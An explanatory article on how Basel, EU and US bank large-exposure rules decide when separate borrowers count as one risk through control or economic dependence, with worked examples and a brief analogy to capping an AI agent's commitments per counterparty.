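# When several borrowers count as one: connected counterparties in bank large-exposure limits, and what they suggest for capping an AI agent's commitments

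## What does a large-exposure limit do, and why must it decide who counts as one borrower?

A large-exposure limit caps how much a bank may have at risk with any one borrower. It is meant only to ensure that the bank survives the loss if that borrower suddenly fails and repays nothing. The international standard sets the cap at a quarter of the bank's core capital. It comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing body of central banks and bank supervisors that writes minimum standards, which its members then put into their own law.

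Supervisors care about concentrated lending because banks keep failing from it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Measuring and Controlling Large Credit Exposures* (1991) describes it as "probably the major single cause of bank failures". The Committee's later consultation paper, *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2013), gives as examples the British bank Johnson Matthey Bankers, which failed in 1984, and the Korean banking crisis of the late 1990s.

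A cap on lending to "any one borrower" does little to limit a bank's risk unless the bank also has a rule for which borrowers to count together. Companies own other companies, guarantee each other's debts and depend on each other's orders, so loans to three companies can carry the same risk as one large loan to a single company.

### Exposure, default and Tier 1 capital

Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed. Suppose a bank has made loans of 12,000 (in millions of any currency). It raised 11,000 from depositors and other lenders, and must repay them in full whatever happens to the loans. The other 1,000 belongs to the shareholders, who paid it in or left past profits in the business. When a loan goes bad, the loss comes out of this 1,000 first.

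Tier 1 capital is the part of a bank's own funds that absorbs losses while the bank keeps operating. Its best-quality component consists mostly of ordinary shares and retained earnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2023) that the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, issued to Wyelands Bank, a small lender. In the example, the bank's whole 1,000 is Tier 1 capital.

A borrower defaults when it fails to pay what it owes. Suppose a borrower that owes 250 defaults and the bank recovers nothing. The bank now has loans of 11,750 against debts of 11,000, so its capital has dropped to 750, but it is still solvent. If the same borrower had owed 1,100, the bank would be left with loans of 10,900 against debts of 11,000, and that single default would have made it insolvent.

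A bank's exposure to a borrower is the amount at risk if the borrower fails. It includes loans, bonds, shares, derivatives, guarantees and promises to lend. Bankers speak of a "counterparty", the person or organisation on the other side of a transaction, because many of the parties that can cost a bank money never borrowed from it. The Basel Committee argued in 1991 for including credit lines that the customer has not yet used, because a customer in trouble will very probably draw on them. The Federal Reserve Board's *Single Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018) says that older American limits often left out derivatives and some securities financing, and did not apply to a banking group as a whole.

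The measure is deliberately crude. A loan of 100 counts as 100 whether the borrower is the safest company in the country or a shaky one. The Basel Committee proposed in 2013 to ignore both credit quality and whatever the bank might recover in bankruptcy, because the limit exists to bound the largest possible loss. It also excluded banks' own risk models, because a model can be wrong and two banks' models can produce different results for the same loan.

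Under the current standard, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures*, eligible financial collateral reduces the exposure a bank must count, but a mortgage over a building does not. A guarantee reduces the exposure to the borrower, but the bank must then record an exposure to the guarantor. This matters when many borrowers rely on the same provider of protection. The Basel Committee recalled that a central worry about the insurer AIG in September 2008 was that several of the world's most important financial institutions were thought to have bought large amounts of credit protection from it.

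### The thresholds

Three percentages of Tier 1 capital do most of the work in the Basel standard.

| Share of Tier 1 capital | For the example bank | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | At or above this an exposure is "large" and the bank must report it to its supervisor |
| 15% | 150 | Ceiling when both the bank and its counterparty are global systemically important banks |
| 25% | 250 | Ceiling for other counterparties, and for groups that count as one |

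The ceilings apply at all times. A bank that breaches one must tell its supervisor immediately and fix the breach quickly. Banks must also report their 20 largest exposures, whatever their size. The Financial Stability Institute's *Large exposures standard* (2022) lists the exposures that are exempt from the cap: those to governments and their central banks, those to certain clearing houses, and loans between banks that last less than a day.

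The stricter 15% limit applies to lending among the banks whose failure could shake the whole financial system. The Basel Committee describes two ways trouble at one such institution can spread. Investors may suspect that others hold similar bad assets, or that others have lent heavily to the troubled institution. The tighter limit addresses the second by reducing how much these banks may have at risk with each other.

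The Basel Committee chose the 25% figure by judgment, not from a model. In 1991 most countries' limits fell between 10% and 40% of capital. The Committee judged that a limit below 10% would be unrealistic given what banks already held, and that one above 25% would loosen the rules in most countries. Most countries already met the 25% ceiling, so the Committee was asking only those with higher limits to tighten them. It later kept the percentage but applied it to Tier 1 capital instead of total capital, which also includes instruments that absorb losses only once a bank has failed. A bank with 1,000 of Tier 1 capital and 300 of those instruments could have had up to 325 at risk with one borrower under the old limit, and can have up to 250 under the new one. In 2013 the Committee reasoned, convincingly, that a rule meant to keep a bank from failing should count only capital that absorbs losses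 before it fails.

Even with a 25% cap, four borrowers at the limit can together owe the example bank 1,000, which is all of its Tier 1 capital. The cap protects the bank only to the extent that the four are unlikely to fail together.

### Why ordinary capital rules do not cover this

Banks already have to hold capital against their loans, and more against risky loans than safe ones. Why do they also need a separate limit on large exposures?

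Minimum capital requirements, in the Basel Committee's words, "implicitly assume that a bank holds infinitely granular portfolios", meaning a loan book made up of countless tiny loans, none of which matters by itself. The charge for each loan therefore depends on how risky that loan is, not on how much of the book it makes up.

Suppose the example bank has split its 12,000 into 12,000 loans of 1. Each has a 1% chance of defaulting this year, the defaults are independent, and the bank recovers nothing from a default. The expected loss is 120, and with so many loans the actual loss will almost always fall between about 90 and 150, so capital of 1,000 is ample. Now suppose the bank has instead made 12 loans of 1,000, on the same assumptions. The expected loss is still 120, but there is about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) that at least one loan defaults, and a single default wipes out the bank's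 capital. A requirement that adds up the risk of each loan separately would be the same in both cases.

Supervisors can ask a bank to hold extra capital if its lending is concentrated in a few borrowers. The Basel Committee does not think this is enough, because practice differs between countries and the extra capital was never designed to cover one very large default. The large-exposure limit is a backstop meant to ensure that no single failure can wipe out more than a quarter of a bank's Tier 1 capital, regardless of the capital calculation.

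A large-exposure limit is a backstop for one bank at a time, which is a real weakness because it does not show the bank what a client owes elsewhere. Archegos Capital Management, a firm investing one family's wealth, built up huge positions in a few shares through contracts with several banks, and defaulted in March 2021. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl (2023) point out in *Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures* that none of the banks knew how large the firm's positions with the others were.

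### Three loans of 100

Suppose the example bank lends 100 each to companies A, B and C. Each loan is 10% of Tier 1 capital, so the bank reports all three as large exposures, but each is well under the ceiling of 250. If the companies are unconnected, the bank has complied.

Now suppose that A owns B and C, or that B and C sell nearly everything they make to A and could not find another buyer. The bank in effect has 300 at risk with one borrower, 50 over the cap. The loans are the same as before, but the bank is more likely to lose all three at once. If each company has a 1% chance of failing this year and the failures are independent, the chance of losing the full 300 is one in a million. If the failure of one brings down the rest, the chance is about one in a hundred.

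The Basel term for such a set is a "group of connected counterparties", and the bank must treat the group as a single counterparty. The rules are meant to identify borrowers that form a "single risk", where trouble at one would probably bring trouble at the others. The two grounds for grouping companies are control of one by another and economic dependence without control.

Without a grouping rule, a company that wanted to borrow 1,000 could easily get around the cap by setting up ten subsidiaries and having each borrow 100. The Basel Committee noted in 1991 that customers sometimes go to great lengths to hide the links between parts of the same business group. It also noted that when a bank gets into trouble, several of its large exposures often turn out to have been a single exposure.

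Wyelands Bank, the small lender mentioned above, had this problem on a much larger scale. Its owner also controlled the GFG Alliance, an international group of steel, mining and energy businesses. From June 2017 Wyelands made separate loans to five companies that were buying generators from a GFG business, and in September 2018 to twelve companies in connection with the purchase of power plants from the same seller. The five loans together came to well over 25% of the bank's capital, and the twelve came to more than all of it. Wyelands did not add up the loans in either group. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the bank had broken the 25% limit in at least three of the four sets of deals it examined, and would have fined it £8.5 million had the bank not been winding down. By the end of 2022 Wyelands had set aside provisions for the whole of its remaining loan book of £190.9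 million, meaning it expected to get none of it back.

A rule can also group borrowers that it should keep separate. If A, B and C are independent but the bank has to treat them as one, it must turn away 50 of sound lending. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether they worry more about grouping too many borrowers or too few.

### Where the rules stand

The idea of a single risk is older than the Basel rules. In its January 1991 guidance, the Basel Committee offered supervisors a definition from a December 1986 European Commission recommendation, which already included both control and economic dependence. The guidance calls linked borrowers "related" and uses "connected" for people and firms with ties to the lending bank itself, which can confuse readers comparing it with newer texts. The definition was only a suggestion, and in its 2013 review the Committee found that banks differed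 considerably in how they added exposures together and how they decided which companies belonged in one group.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published the binding version, *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures*, in April 2014. It fixed the 25% and 15% ceilings and set the reporting threshold at 10%, up from the 5% the Committee had first proposed. It took effect on 1 January 2019 and is now part of the consolidated Basel Framework, under the code LEX. It applies to internationally active banks, but countries may set stricter rules and may extend it to smaller banks.

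In the European Union, the Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 sets the limit and uses the term "clients" where Basel uses "counterparties". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1728* (2024) lists the circumstances in which clients form a single risk. It has been in force since 8 July 2024 and binds banks directly in every member state. Until then, banks had relied on guidelines adopted in 2017 by the European Banking Authority, the EU's bank rule-writing agency. Much of that text now duplicated the law, so the European Banking Authority (2026) decided in March 2026 to delete the sections on control, on economic dependency and on the two combined. The agency's *The EBA streamlines its Guidelines on connected clients* (2026) announced the change on 29 April. The rest of the guidelines still applies.

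The Federal Reserve Board adopted the American version, the single-counterparty credit limits, in 2018 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the financial crisis. Compliance began in 2020. The percentages match Basel's, but the 15% ceiling also covers what the largest American banks have at risk with any non-bank financial company that the Board supervises. The current text, the eCFR's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits* (2018), covers only the largest banking groups. It defines "counterparty" to include a company together with its affiliates, so some of the grouping happens before any test of connection is applied.

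A cap on an AI agent's commitments can have the same gap. An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone, its principal, for example by buying, booking or contracting. A principal worried about one bad deal might cap what the agent may commit to any single party at 250. The agent then places an order of 100 with each of three sellers owned by the same company. Each order is within the cap, but 300 of the principal's money depends on that company. The cap therefore needs its own rule for what counts as one party. The banking rule may not carry over unchanged, because it was designed for only one kind of harm, a counterparty that cannot pay.

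## When does control make several borrowers one risk?

One company controls another when it can direct what the other does, usually because it holds most of the votes at shareholders' meetings. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the EU's current rule, explains in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2022) why control matters to a lender. A controlling owner has legally enforceable rights over the company, and an owner in financial trouble will presumably use them to pull out capital or cash, which weakens the company.

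Suppose A owns all of B, and both have borrowed from the example bank. B holds 40 in cash for its next repayment. A cannot pay its own creditors, so it makes B pay it the 40 as a dividend. B then misses its repayment, even though its business is profitable.

This argument works in only one direction. If B fails because nobody wants its products, A loses its investment but usually does not have to repay B's debts. The bank must group the two anyway. That seems right for a limit on the largest possible loss, because A's failure is enough to cost the bank both loans.

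### The Basel test

Under the Basel Committee's standard, if one company owns more than 50% of the voting rights in another, a bank must automatically treat the first as controlling the second, even if the first has never interfered in how the second is run.

At 50% or below, the bank has to look for other routes to control:

- **Voting agreements.** A holds 35% of the votes, and two other shareholders with 10% each have agreed to vote with it. A commands 55%.
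- **Influence over the board.** The clearest case is a right to appoint or remove most of the directors. The standard also covers a company where most of the directors hold their seats solely because of one shareholder's votes. That can happen with a 40% stake if the other shareholders rarely turn up.
- **Influence over senior management.** A contract may let an outsider steer the company's policies, for instance by requiring its consent to key decisions.

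After that, the bank is expected to consult international accounting standards for further guidance on what control means.

Control can be indirect. If A holds 60% of B and B holds 60% of C, A can decide how B votes and so controls C, even though A's financial share of C is only 36%. The test is based on the power to give orders, which lets an owner take money out.

Only the first step is mechanical, because the standard sets no numerical threshold for "significant influence", the phrase it uses for both boards and management. Ordinary loan contracts often give lenders a say over some large decisions, so a bank has to judge whether a right of consent amounts to control or only protects the lender.

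### The EU starts with the accounts

The European Commission's regulation leads to much the same result as the Basel text, but its Article 1 starts with accounting standards, which come last in Basel. A parent company usually has to publish consolidated accounts, which present it and the companies it controls as if they were a single business. If the law requires one client to include another in its consolidated accounts, the bank must treat them as a single risk. The bank must do so even when an exemption allows the parent to leave a subsidiary out of those accounts.

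Starting there saves work, because the parent and its auditors have already had to decide which companies it controls. But the EBA points out that the EU's accounting directive gives member states several options, so what counts as control depends partly on how each country has written the directive into its own law.

Consolidated accounts do not cover everyone. The owner may be a private individual, or a company in a country outside the EU. For these cases Article 1 has a list of circumstances that always count as control:

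- holding a majority of the voting rights
- being able to appoint or remove most of the board
- being able to exercise dominant influence under a law, a contract or the company's own articles

A second list gives circumstances that "may" count: the power to decide a company's strategy or direct its activities, to decide important transactions such as transfers of profits, or to coordinate the management of one or more companies. The list is open-ended, so a bank must also look for circumstances that are not on it.

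It is not entirely clear how much discretion the second list leaves. In its draft preamble, the EBA wrote that these circumstances "could be seen as" dominant influence. In the final preamble, the Commission wrote that they "should be considered as" dominant influence, and so as meeting the conditions for a single risk, but the article itself still uses "may". The preamble also tells banks to assume a single risk when they are unsure which category a connection belongs to, so a cautious bank will group the clients.

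Since leaving the EU, the UK has continued to start with clients' consolidated accounts. In *Identification of groups of connected clients for large exposures purposes* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to group clients by these accounts and, where there are no such accounts, to look for a similar parent-subsidiary relationship.

### The US builds control into the word "counterparty"

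The American limits cover most cases of control by counting a company and its affiliates as one counterparty from the start. Under the eCFR text, a company's affiliates are its subsidiaries and any other company, such as its parent, that is consolidated with it under the applicable accounting standards. A company that is not subject to such standards is an affiliate if it would have been consolidated under them.

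The Federal Reserve Board first proposed a broader test, under which a counterparty would also have included any company in which it held 25% of the votes or of the equity. Commenters objected that this was complicated and would include companies that posed little risk. Under the proposal, a joint venture owned 51% by the lending bank and 49% by one of its borrowers could also have been part of both the lender and the borrower. The Board switched to consolidation, which typically requires a stake larger than 25%. A venture that the bank consolidates is now part of the bank, whoever else has invested in it.

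The 25% figure remains in a second test, which applies only when the bank's exposure to some counterparty exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. The bank must then check whether one counterparty holds 25% or more of any class of voting shares in another, or controls the election of most of its directors. In the Board's example, a lender has exposures of 6.5% of its Tier 1 capital to a bank and 2.0% to a fund which that bank sponsors. The sponsoring bank holds less than 25% of the fund's votes but can appoint most of its directors, so the lender must record a single exposure of 8.5%.

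Basel's other criteria, such as influence over management, appear in the American rule only as factors that the Board may weigh when deciding whether to order a bank to group two counterparties. Banks do not have to apply these criteria themselves.

The 5% threshold means the second test rarely applies. In data on the largest American banks and their biggest counterparties, the Board found only about 20 exposures a year above that level since 2012, for all the banks combined. The threshold can also let a bank's total exposure to connected borrowers exceed the cap. An investor and ten companies in which it holds 30% could each owe the example bank 50. That comes to 550, more than twice the cap, but no single exposure exceeds 5%, so the test doesn't apply. The Board can order the bank to add the exposures up, but only if it finds evasion. Basel sets no such threshold for control, only for economic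 dependence.

Similarly, a bank counts an individual alone until its exposure to that person exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. Above that, it counts the person together with their spouse, minor children, and any adult children living in their home. Commenters had warned that tracking family ties across millions of customers might be impossible. The EU has no fixed list of relatives. When banks and supervisors asked for clarification, the EBA declined to write one, saying that each case needs its own assessment.

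The three approaches agree on the easy cases and differ most where an owner has a large stake short of a majority.

| Owner's position | Basel | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the votes | Control, automatically | Control | Usually an affiliate, so part of the same counterparty |
| 30% of the votes, no other rights | Control only if another criterion is met | Control only if there is other evidence of it | Control, once an exposure exceeds 5% of Tier 1 |
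| Few shares, but appoints most of the board | Counts towards control | Control | Control, once an exposure exceeds 5% of Tier 1, if not already an affiliate |

### Sister companies and equal owners

Suppose the example bank lends 150 each to B and C. Both are subsidiaries of A, to which the bank has lent nothing. Neither B nor C controls the other, so they do not literally meet a definition that requires one client to control another.

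The European Commission closed this gap by treating companies in the same consolidated accounts as connected even if the bank has no exposure to whoever controls them, because trouble can still spread through the group. The bank therefore has an exposure of 300 and is over the cap. American rules give the same result, since B and C are each consolidated with A and so belong to one counterparty. The Basel text has no equivalent sentence. It requires that "one of the counterparties" control the others, so to connect B and C a bank would have to rely on the text's general description of a group whose members would very likely fail together, or on the separate test for economic dependence.

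Even when the owner is a person who publishes no accounts, the EU regulation connects companies in which the same people hold most of the votes, but it lists this under economic dependence rather than control. It does the same with companies that share most of their directors. The bank adds up the loans either way.

Joint control is a harder case, because when two shareholders each own half of a company, neither has a majority and each can block the other. Some respondents to the EBA's consultation asked how to treat partners who hold 50% each or a third each. The EBA answered that joint control is not control in the legal sense, but may be a form of economic dependence. In its example, two shareholders, P1 and P2, each own half of companies A, B and C. Suppose the example bank has lent 60 to each company, 50 to P1 and 40 to P2.

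The bank first asks whether one shareholder in fact dominates. If P1 does, then P1 and the three companies form a control group of 230, which is within the cap. The bank then asks whether financial trouble could spread between P1 and P2. If it cannot rule that out, all five form one group of 270, which breaches the cap. If it can, it must still check whether trouble at P2 could bring down the companies. If so, P2 and the companies form a second group of 220, in addition to the first.

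Whether the bank has broken the law depends on the relationship between two people or firms that may appear on paper as equal partners, and the bank may know little about that relationship.

The American test avoids the inquiry. Each 50% owner holds more than 25% of the votes, so each one controls the company once the threshold is passed. By the same logic, four shareholders with a quarter each would all be controllers, even though none of them could outvote the others. That is a strange description of who runs the company, but it makes sense as a precaution and is much easier to apply.

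### Shell companies and hidden owners

Suppose one person secretly controls two shell companies, which do no business of their own. One shell owns borrower B and the other owns borrower C, so the borrowers' share registers show two different parents.

The EBA requires the bank to identify the ultimate beneficial owner, the person behind the shares, and apply the same questions about votes, board seats and strategy to that person. The bank must do the same for passive investors and for small shareholders who act in concert. This closes the loophole only if the bank can find out who the beneficial owner is.

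Shareholdings may not show who controls funds and other lenders outside bank regulation. The EBA (2026) warns in its current guidelines that control of these entities will most likely rest on contracts, an unwritten expectation of support, or even a shared brand. Accounts are also a poor guide. The Federal Reserve Board notes that a fund's accounts are generally not consolidated with its manager's, except in periods such as the fund's launch, when the manager may own most of it.

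Sometimes a bank attributes an exposure to the wrong borrower. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that Wyelands, a small lender whose owner also controlled the GFG businesses, had recorded some exposures to GFG companies as exposures to GFG's trading partners. The timing of a resignation can also bear on whether a bank has breached the limit, as it did in a later case in which the PRA fined a former Wyelands director £72,000.

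### When control does not mean a single risk

Borrowers linked by control are presumed to be a single risk, but a bank can rebut that presumption. Basel allows this "in exceptional cases", for example where governance safeguards protect a company from its owner, but the bank has to convince its supervisor. A UK bank must submit its analysis. An American bank must apply in writing, and the Federal Reserve Board may grant only temporary relief. Pozdyshev and colleagues, who interviewed ten supervisory authorities, report that loans to connected borrowers are not always added together, because the link is sometimes too weak for the borrowers to form a single risk.

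The EBA's worked example of a successful rebuttal involves special purpose vehicles, companies set up to hold one pool of assets. A might be a car lender that sells a batch of its loans to B, a company it controls, which pays for them by issuing bonds to investors. The drivers' repayments go to the bondholders. A does the same with two more companies, C and D. The bank in the example has 120 at risk with A, 80 with B, 60 with C and 70 with D, or 330 in all.

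To treat a vehicle as separate from A, the bank has to check at least four things:

1. **Is the vehicle's financial health independent of A's?** If it relies on A for funding, it probably is not. Some of the accounting criteria that stop A from removing the vehicle or its assets from its own books are another warning sign.
2. **Are its assets out of reach if A goes bankrupt?** A's creditors must have no claim on the car loans. The bank also checks that the vehicle's bonds are normally backed by debts that third parties owe, as the drivers' loans are here.
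3. **Can it keep running without A?** The contracts should separate the vehicle's obligations from A's and ensure that someone goes on collecting the repayments. The bank also looks at protections for investors built into the deal.
4. **Do A and the vehicle deal at arm's length?** Their transactions should meet the EU's conditions for dealings between independent parties.

The second check addresses the original worry, that an owner will drain a company. The first and third cover the case of a vehicle that nobody has drained but that cannot function once A is gone. Showing that A is healthy would not help the bank, because the limit is meant for the case where A fails.

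In the EBA's example, B and C pass and D does not. The bank must then group A with D, which gives an exposure of 190 instead of 330, and keep a full record of how it reached that conclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority uses nearly the same example but says only that a British bank "may" work through the list. It is no less strict about the result, which it illustrates with a vehicle so thoroughly ring-fenced that there is "no possible channel of contagion".

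Respondents asked the EBA for further guidance on other kinds of ring-fenced borrower. It left those to case-by-case analysis, partly because whether a ring-fence holds may depend on national insolvency law.

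## When does economic dependence make separate borrowers one risk?

Two companies with different owners can fail together if one depends on the other for its income. Suppose a workshop sells all its seats to one car maker. If the car maker stops paying for seats, the workshop will soon miss its loan payments. The car maker has no votes in the workshop and cannot order it to hand over cash, so a bank that looks only for control will miss the link.

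Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's standard, a bank must group two counterparties if financial problems at one would be likely to cause funding or repayment difficulties at the other. Dependence in one direction is enough. For example, a bank might lend to a car maker and to a workshop that depends on it for business. The car maker might hardly be affected if the workshop closed, but if the car maker failed, the bank could lose both loans, so it has to count them as one exposure.

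### The seven Basel criteria

The standard lists seven circumstances that a bank must consider at a minimum:

1. At least half of one party's gross receipts or gross spending in a year comes from dealings with the other. A landlord gets 80% of its income from one tenant.
2. One party has guaranteed the other's debt, or is liable for it in some other way, and would probably default if it had to pay. A family firm guarantees a hotel's loan that is larger than everything the firm owns.
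3. One party sells a significant part of its output to the other and could not easily find other customers. The workshop's seats fit only one maker's cars.
4. Both parties expect to repay their loans from the same source, and neither has other income that would cover the debt. Two companies each own half of a toll bridge and have no income except the tolls.
5. Financial problems at one party would probably stop the other from repaying in full and on time. A developer owes a builder for a whole block of flats.
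6. The insolvency or default of one party would probably go together with that of the other. A franchised restaurant would close if the company behind the brand did.
7. Both parties get most of their funding from one source and could not find another if it defaulted. Two car-loan companies borrow nearly all their money from the same finance house.

Criteria 5 and 6 nearly repeat the definition. Two respondents to the EBA's 2022 consultation objected to a similar entry in the EU's list, arguing that it described the result of dependence rather than a separate kind, but the EBA kept it. An entry like this is useful as a catch-all, since nobody can list every way one business may rely on another.

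### Could the dependent party find a replacement?

Under the Basel standard, a bank may treat two counterparties as separate even if they meet a criterion for economic dependence. To do so, it must show its supervisor that the dependent one could get through the other's difficulties, or even its default, by finding new business partners or funding "within an appropriate time period".

Suppose the example bank, with its cap of 250, has lent 140 to a landlord and 130 to the tenant who pays 80% of the landlord's receipts. Each loan is within the cap, but together they come to 270, which is a breach unless the landlord could quickly re-let the building.

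How quickly the landlord must replace the tenant depends on its finances. Say it receives 20 a year in rent, 16 from this tenant and 4 from a few small shops. It pays the bank 12 a year and spends 3 on upkeep. If the tenant fails, the landlord has 4 coming in and 15 going out, a shortfall of 11 a year. With 6 in cash, it could last about six and a half months. A new tenant would have to start paying within that time, at a rent of at least 11 a year, which is about 31% below the old rent.

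If similar buildings nearby usually find a tenant within three months at close to the old rent, the bank has a good case for keeping the loans separate. If they tend to stand empty for a year, it must group the loans and reduce them by at least 20.

The European Commission's regulation lists several circumstances of economic dependence that apply only if a client cannot replace the relationship "in a timely manner without incurring excessive additional costs". Additional costs or lost revenue are excessive if they could cause repayment difficulties. The EBA explained that a replacement is timely if it comes soon enough to avoid those difficulties.

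Under the EBA's *Guidelines on connected clients under Article 4(1)(39) of Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), a bank need not group a client with a business partner if it can demonstrate that the client would still repay after losing that partner, even if the replacement is worse. The client may earn lower margins, or may have to cut costs or turn to other lines of business.

The rules do not specify which market conditions the bank should assume. In an ordinary year, a landlord who loses one cinema chain may easily find another, but a chain is most likely to fail in a year when nobody is opening cinemas. It makes sense for the bank to assume the conditions in which the tenant would probably fail, because that is when the landlord would need a replacement.

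### What the EU list adds

Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation lists eleven circumstances of economic dependence. Most correspond to a Basel criterion, but some are easier to meet. A guarantee connects two clients if a claim on it would probably cause the guarantor financial problems, while Basel requires that the guarantor would probably default. The entry on output covers services as well as goods.

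Other entries are narrower than Basel's. One entry requires that one client's default be likely to "result in" the other's, not just accompany it. Another narrows Basel's broad criterion about repayment problems to clients who are jointly liable to the bank, such as two business partners who have signed for the same loan.

One addition concerns money that clients already owe each other. Two clients are connected if a significant part of one's receivables or liabilities is with the other, as when a supermarket owes a wholesaler most of the wholesaler's receivables. This entry has no condition about whether the other client can be replaced, which is reasonable because a wholesaler that finds a new customer still needs the old one to pay its debt.

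The remaining additions concern common management and ownership, including companies that share directors or majority owners and companies under unified management that have no common parent. In the EBA's example, a bank that has lent to three companies under unified management must group them unless it can rule out that trouble at one would affect the others.

Three respondents complained in 2022 that the list would create groups automatically, whereas the earlier guidelines had told banks to consider each situation. The EBA replied that regulations are inherently stricter than guidelines, and that a bank can still demonstrate that no single risk exists. The final text reserves this for "exceptional cases". The list is open-ended, like the one for control.

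### Where the US test is narrower

In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board's *Aggregation of exposures to more than one counterparty due to economic interdependence* (2018) treats two counterparties as interdependent if the failure or serious distress of one "would cause" the failure or serious distress of the other. This test is harder to meet than Basel's, which requires only that the other counterparty would be likely to have difficulties. Banks have to evaluate only five factors and, as with control, only for exposures above 5% of Tier 1 capital. The Board can consider other signs if it orders a grouping itself.

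| Link | Basel | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts or spending | 50% or more | A significant part, if the client cannot replace it in time at bearable cost | 50% or more |
| Output sold to one customer | A significant part, if other customers are hard to find | A significant part, if the client cannot replace the customer in time at bearable cost | 25% or more, if other customers are hard to find |
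| Guarantee | Guarantor would probably default | Guarantor would probably have financial problems | Guarantee equals 50% or more of the bank's exposure to the guarantor |
| Same source of repayment | Neither has other sufficient income | As in Basel, if the clients also cannot replace the source | As in Basel, but wages from a shared employer do not count |
| Same source of funding | Most of both parties' funding, with no alternative if the source defaults | As in Basel, with the EU's conditions on time and cost | As in Basel |

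The Federal Reserve (2018) wanted factors that banks could apply with less judgment. Most commenters had called its proposed tests highly subjective and potentially expensive, and warned that banks might struggle to get the information from their customers. In its example, a bank has an exposure of 5.5% of Tier 1 capital to a car manufacturer and 1.5% to a tyre manufacturer that sells everything it makes to the car manufacturer. The bank must count these as a single exposure of 7.0%.

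The Board's proposed guarantee factor depended on whether a claim would probably lead to a default. For simplicity, the final factor instead compares the guarantee with the bank's own exposure to the guarantor. This is easy to calculate but doesn't measure what the guarantor can afford. Suppose the example bank has 200 at risk with a manufacturer that has guaranteed 100 of a dealer's debts. The bank must group the two, even if the manufacturer earns 100 in a week. If the guarantee were for 60, the factor would not apply, even if paying it would ruin the manufacturer.

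In some respects the American test is stricter than Basel's. A supplier that sells 25% of its output to one customer can meet the factor on output. The factor on receipts has no exception for a party that could find a replacement, so an American bank would have to group the landlord and the tenant even if the landlord could re-let the building next week. The bank could then ask the Board for temporary relief, which is available only if the landlord could promptly reduce its reliance on the tenant and relief would be in the public interest.

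The exclusion of wages resolves a question that European banks also faced. In 2016 a respondent asked the EBA whether two people who work for the same company share a source of repayment. The EU regulation has no special rule for employees, so a bank would have to consider whether the two could find other jobs before falling behind on their loans.

### Half of receipts, or "a significant part"?

The EBA has twice considered a fixed percentage. Its 2016 draft guidelines proposed a threshold of "at least 50%" for several kinds of dependence, including receipts and output. In 2022 it asked whether the new regulation should use Basel's 50% threshold for receipts and spending. Most respondents opposed a binding threshold both times.

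They mainly argued that a company's share of business with one partner does not measure how much losing that partner would hurt it. A farm may sell 60% of its wheat to one mill but be able to switch to another tomorrow. A printer with low profit margins that gets 40% of its income from one customer may not survive losing that customer. One respondent in 2022 warned that banks might stop assessing dependencies below the threshold.

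Banks also had practical objections. In some markets, companies treat the size of their customers' orders as confidential. Other companies would have to give their banks much more detailed documents than they do now. A respondent from the factoring industry, which finances companies by buying their unpaid invoices, said its members' computer systems could not detect such shares. It added that a wider test of dependence would make lending to small firms more expensive.

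Four respondents in 2022 wanted a more precise definition of "a significant part", and some of them thought a number would make banks more consistent. Even they did not want it to be mandatory. The EBA left the number out of the draft regulation but told banks they could use 50% as a starting point for their investigations.

The two approaches differ less than the dispute suggests. Under the Basel standard, a bank can show that two parties are not connected even when the dependence exceeds 50%, and below 50% it must still consider whether one party's problems would probably stop the other from repaying. The threshold mostly determines when a bank has to justify treating the parties as separate. This is somewhat useful, because without a threshold two banks could disagree about whether 55% of a supplier's sales going to one customer is significant.

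### How much trouble is enough?

The Basel standard describes connected counterparties as parties so closely linked that, if one failed, all of them "would very likely fail". But the test that banks apply requires only that the others would be "likely" to have funding or repayment difficulties.

Suppose the bank thinks that if the car maker failed, the workshop would have a 60% chance of missing a payment but only a 20% chance of failing, because it would usually recover after a missed payment. The workshop then meets the test but does not fit the stricter description. Meeting the test is enough under the standard, so the bank must treat the car maker and the workshop as a group.

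Guidelines written in 2009 by the EBA's predecessor referred to "substantial, existence-threatening repayment difficulties". The EBA's new guidelines shortened this to "repayment difficulties", and European banks objected. Almost all the respondents who addressed the change called the shorter phrase vague, and most wanted the old one back. Others suggested grouping clients only if default was highly probable. Respondents expected the shorter phrase to lead to more manual work, artificial groups whose membership kept changing, and different interpretations across the EU.

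The EBA answered that its wording matched the law and that banks had not produced evidence of disproportionate costs. But it added a sentence confirming that a bank need not group two clients if it can show that the failure of one would not cause the other funding or repayment difficulties.

The banks' argument about the purpose of the limit was reasonable, since a late payment does not cost a bank the whole loan. But no bank can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance of an event that has never happened to that borrower. If the estimate will be rough, grouping too many borrowers is safer than grouping too few.

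The EBA's reasoning was weaker when a respondent raised a similar point in 2022. It said that a bank should not consider the dependent client's probability of default, because the limit exists to cap the loss from a sudden failure. That is a good reason to ignore how likely the first failure is, but it doesn't explain how a bank could decide whether a second borrower is "likely" to get into trouble without considering probability.

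### When borrowers share a source of funding

The two car-loan companies in the list of criteria get most of their money from the same finance house. If it fails, both could run out of cash in the same week, even if they have never dealt with each other. They are connected if neither could find another lender.

The EBA does not treat companies as connected just because they raise money in the same market, for example by selling short-term debt to investors. The same is true of small firms in a town that all use the local bank, because they could normally switch to another bank.

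The EBA also excludes clients who depend on their current lender only because their credit is poor. This is harder to justify, because a borrower that no one else will lend to cannot replace its lender, whatever the reason. Presumably the EBA sees poor credit as the borrower's own weakness rather than a link to anyone else.

Banks do not have to collect information about whether their clients share an outside source of funding, but they must use what they already have.

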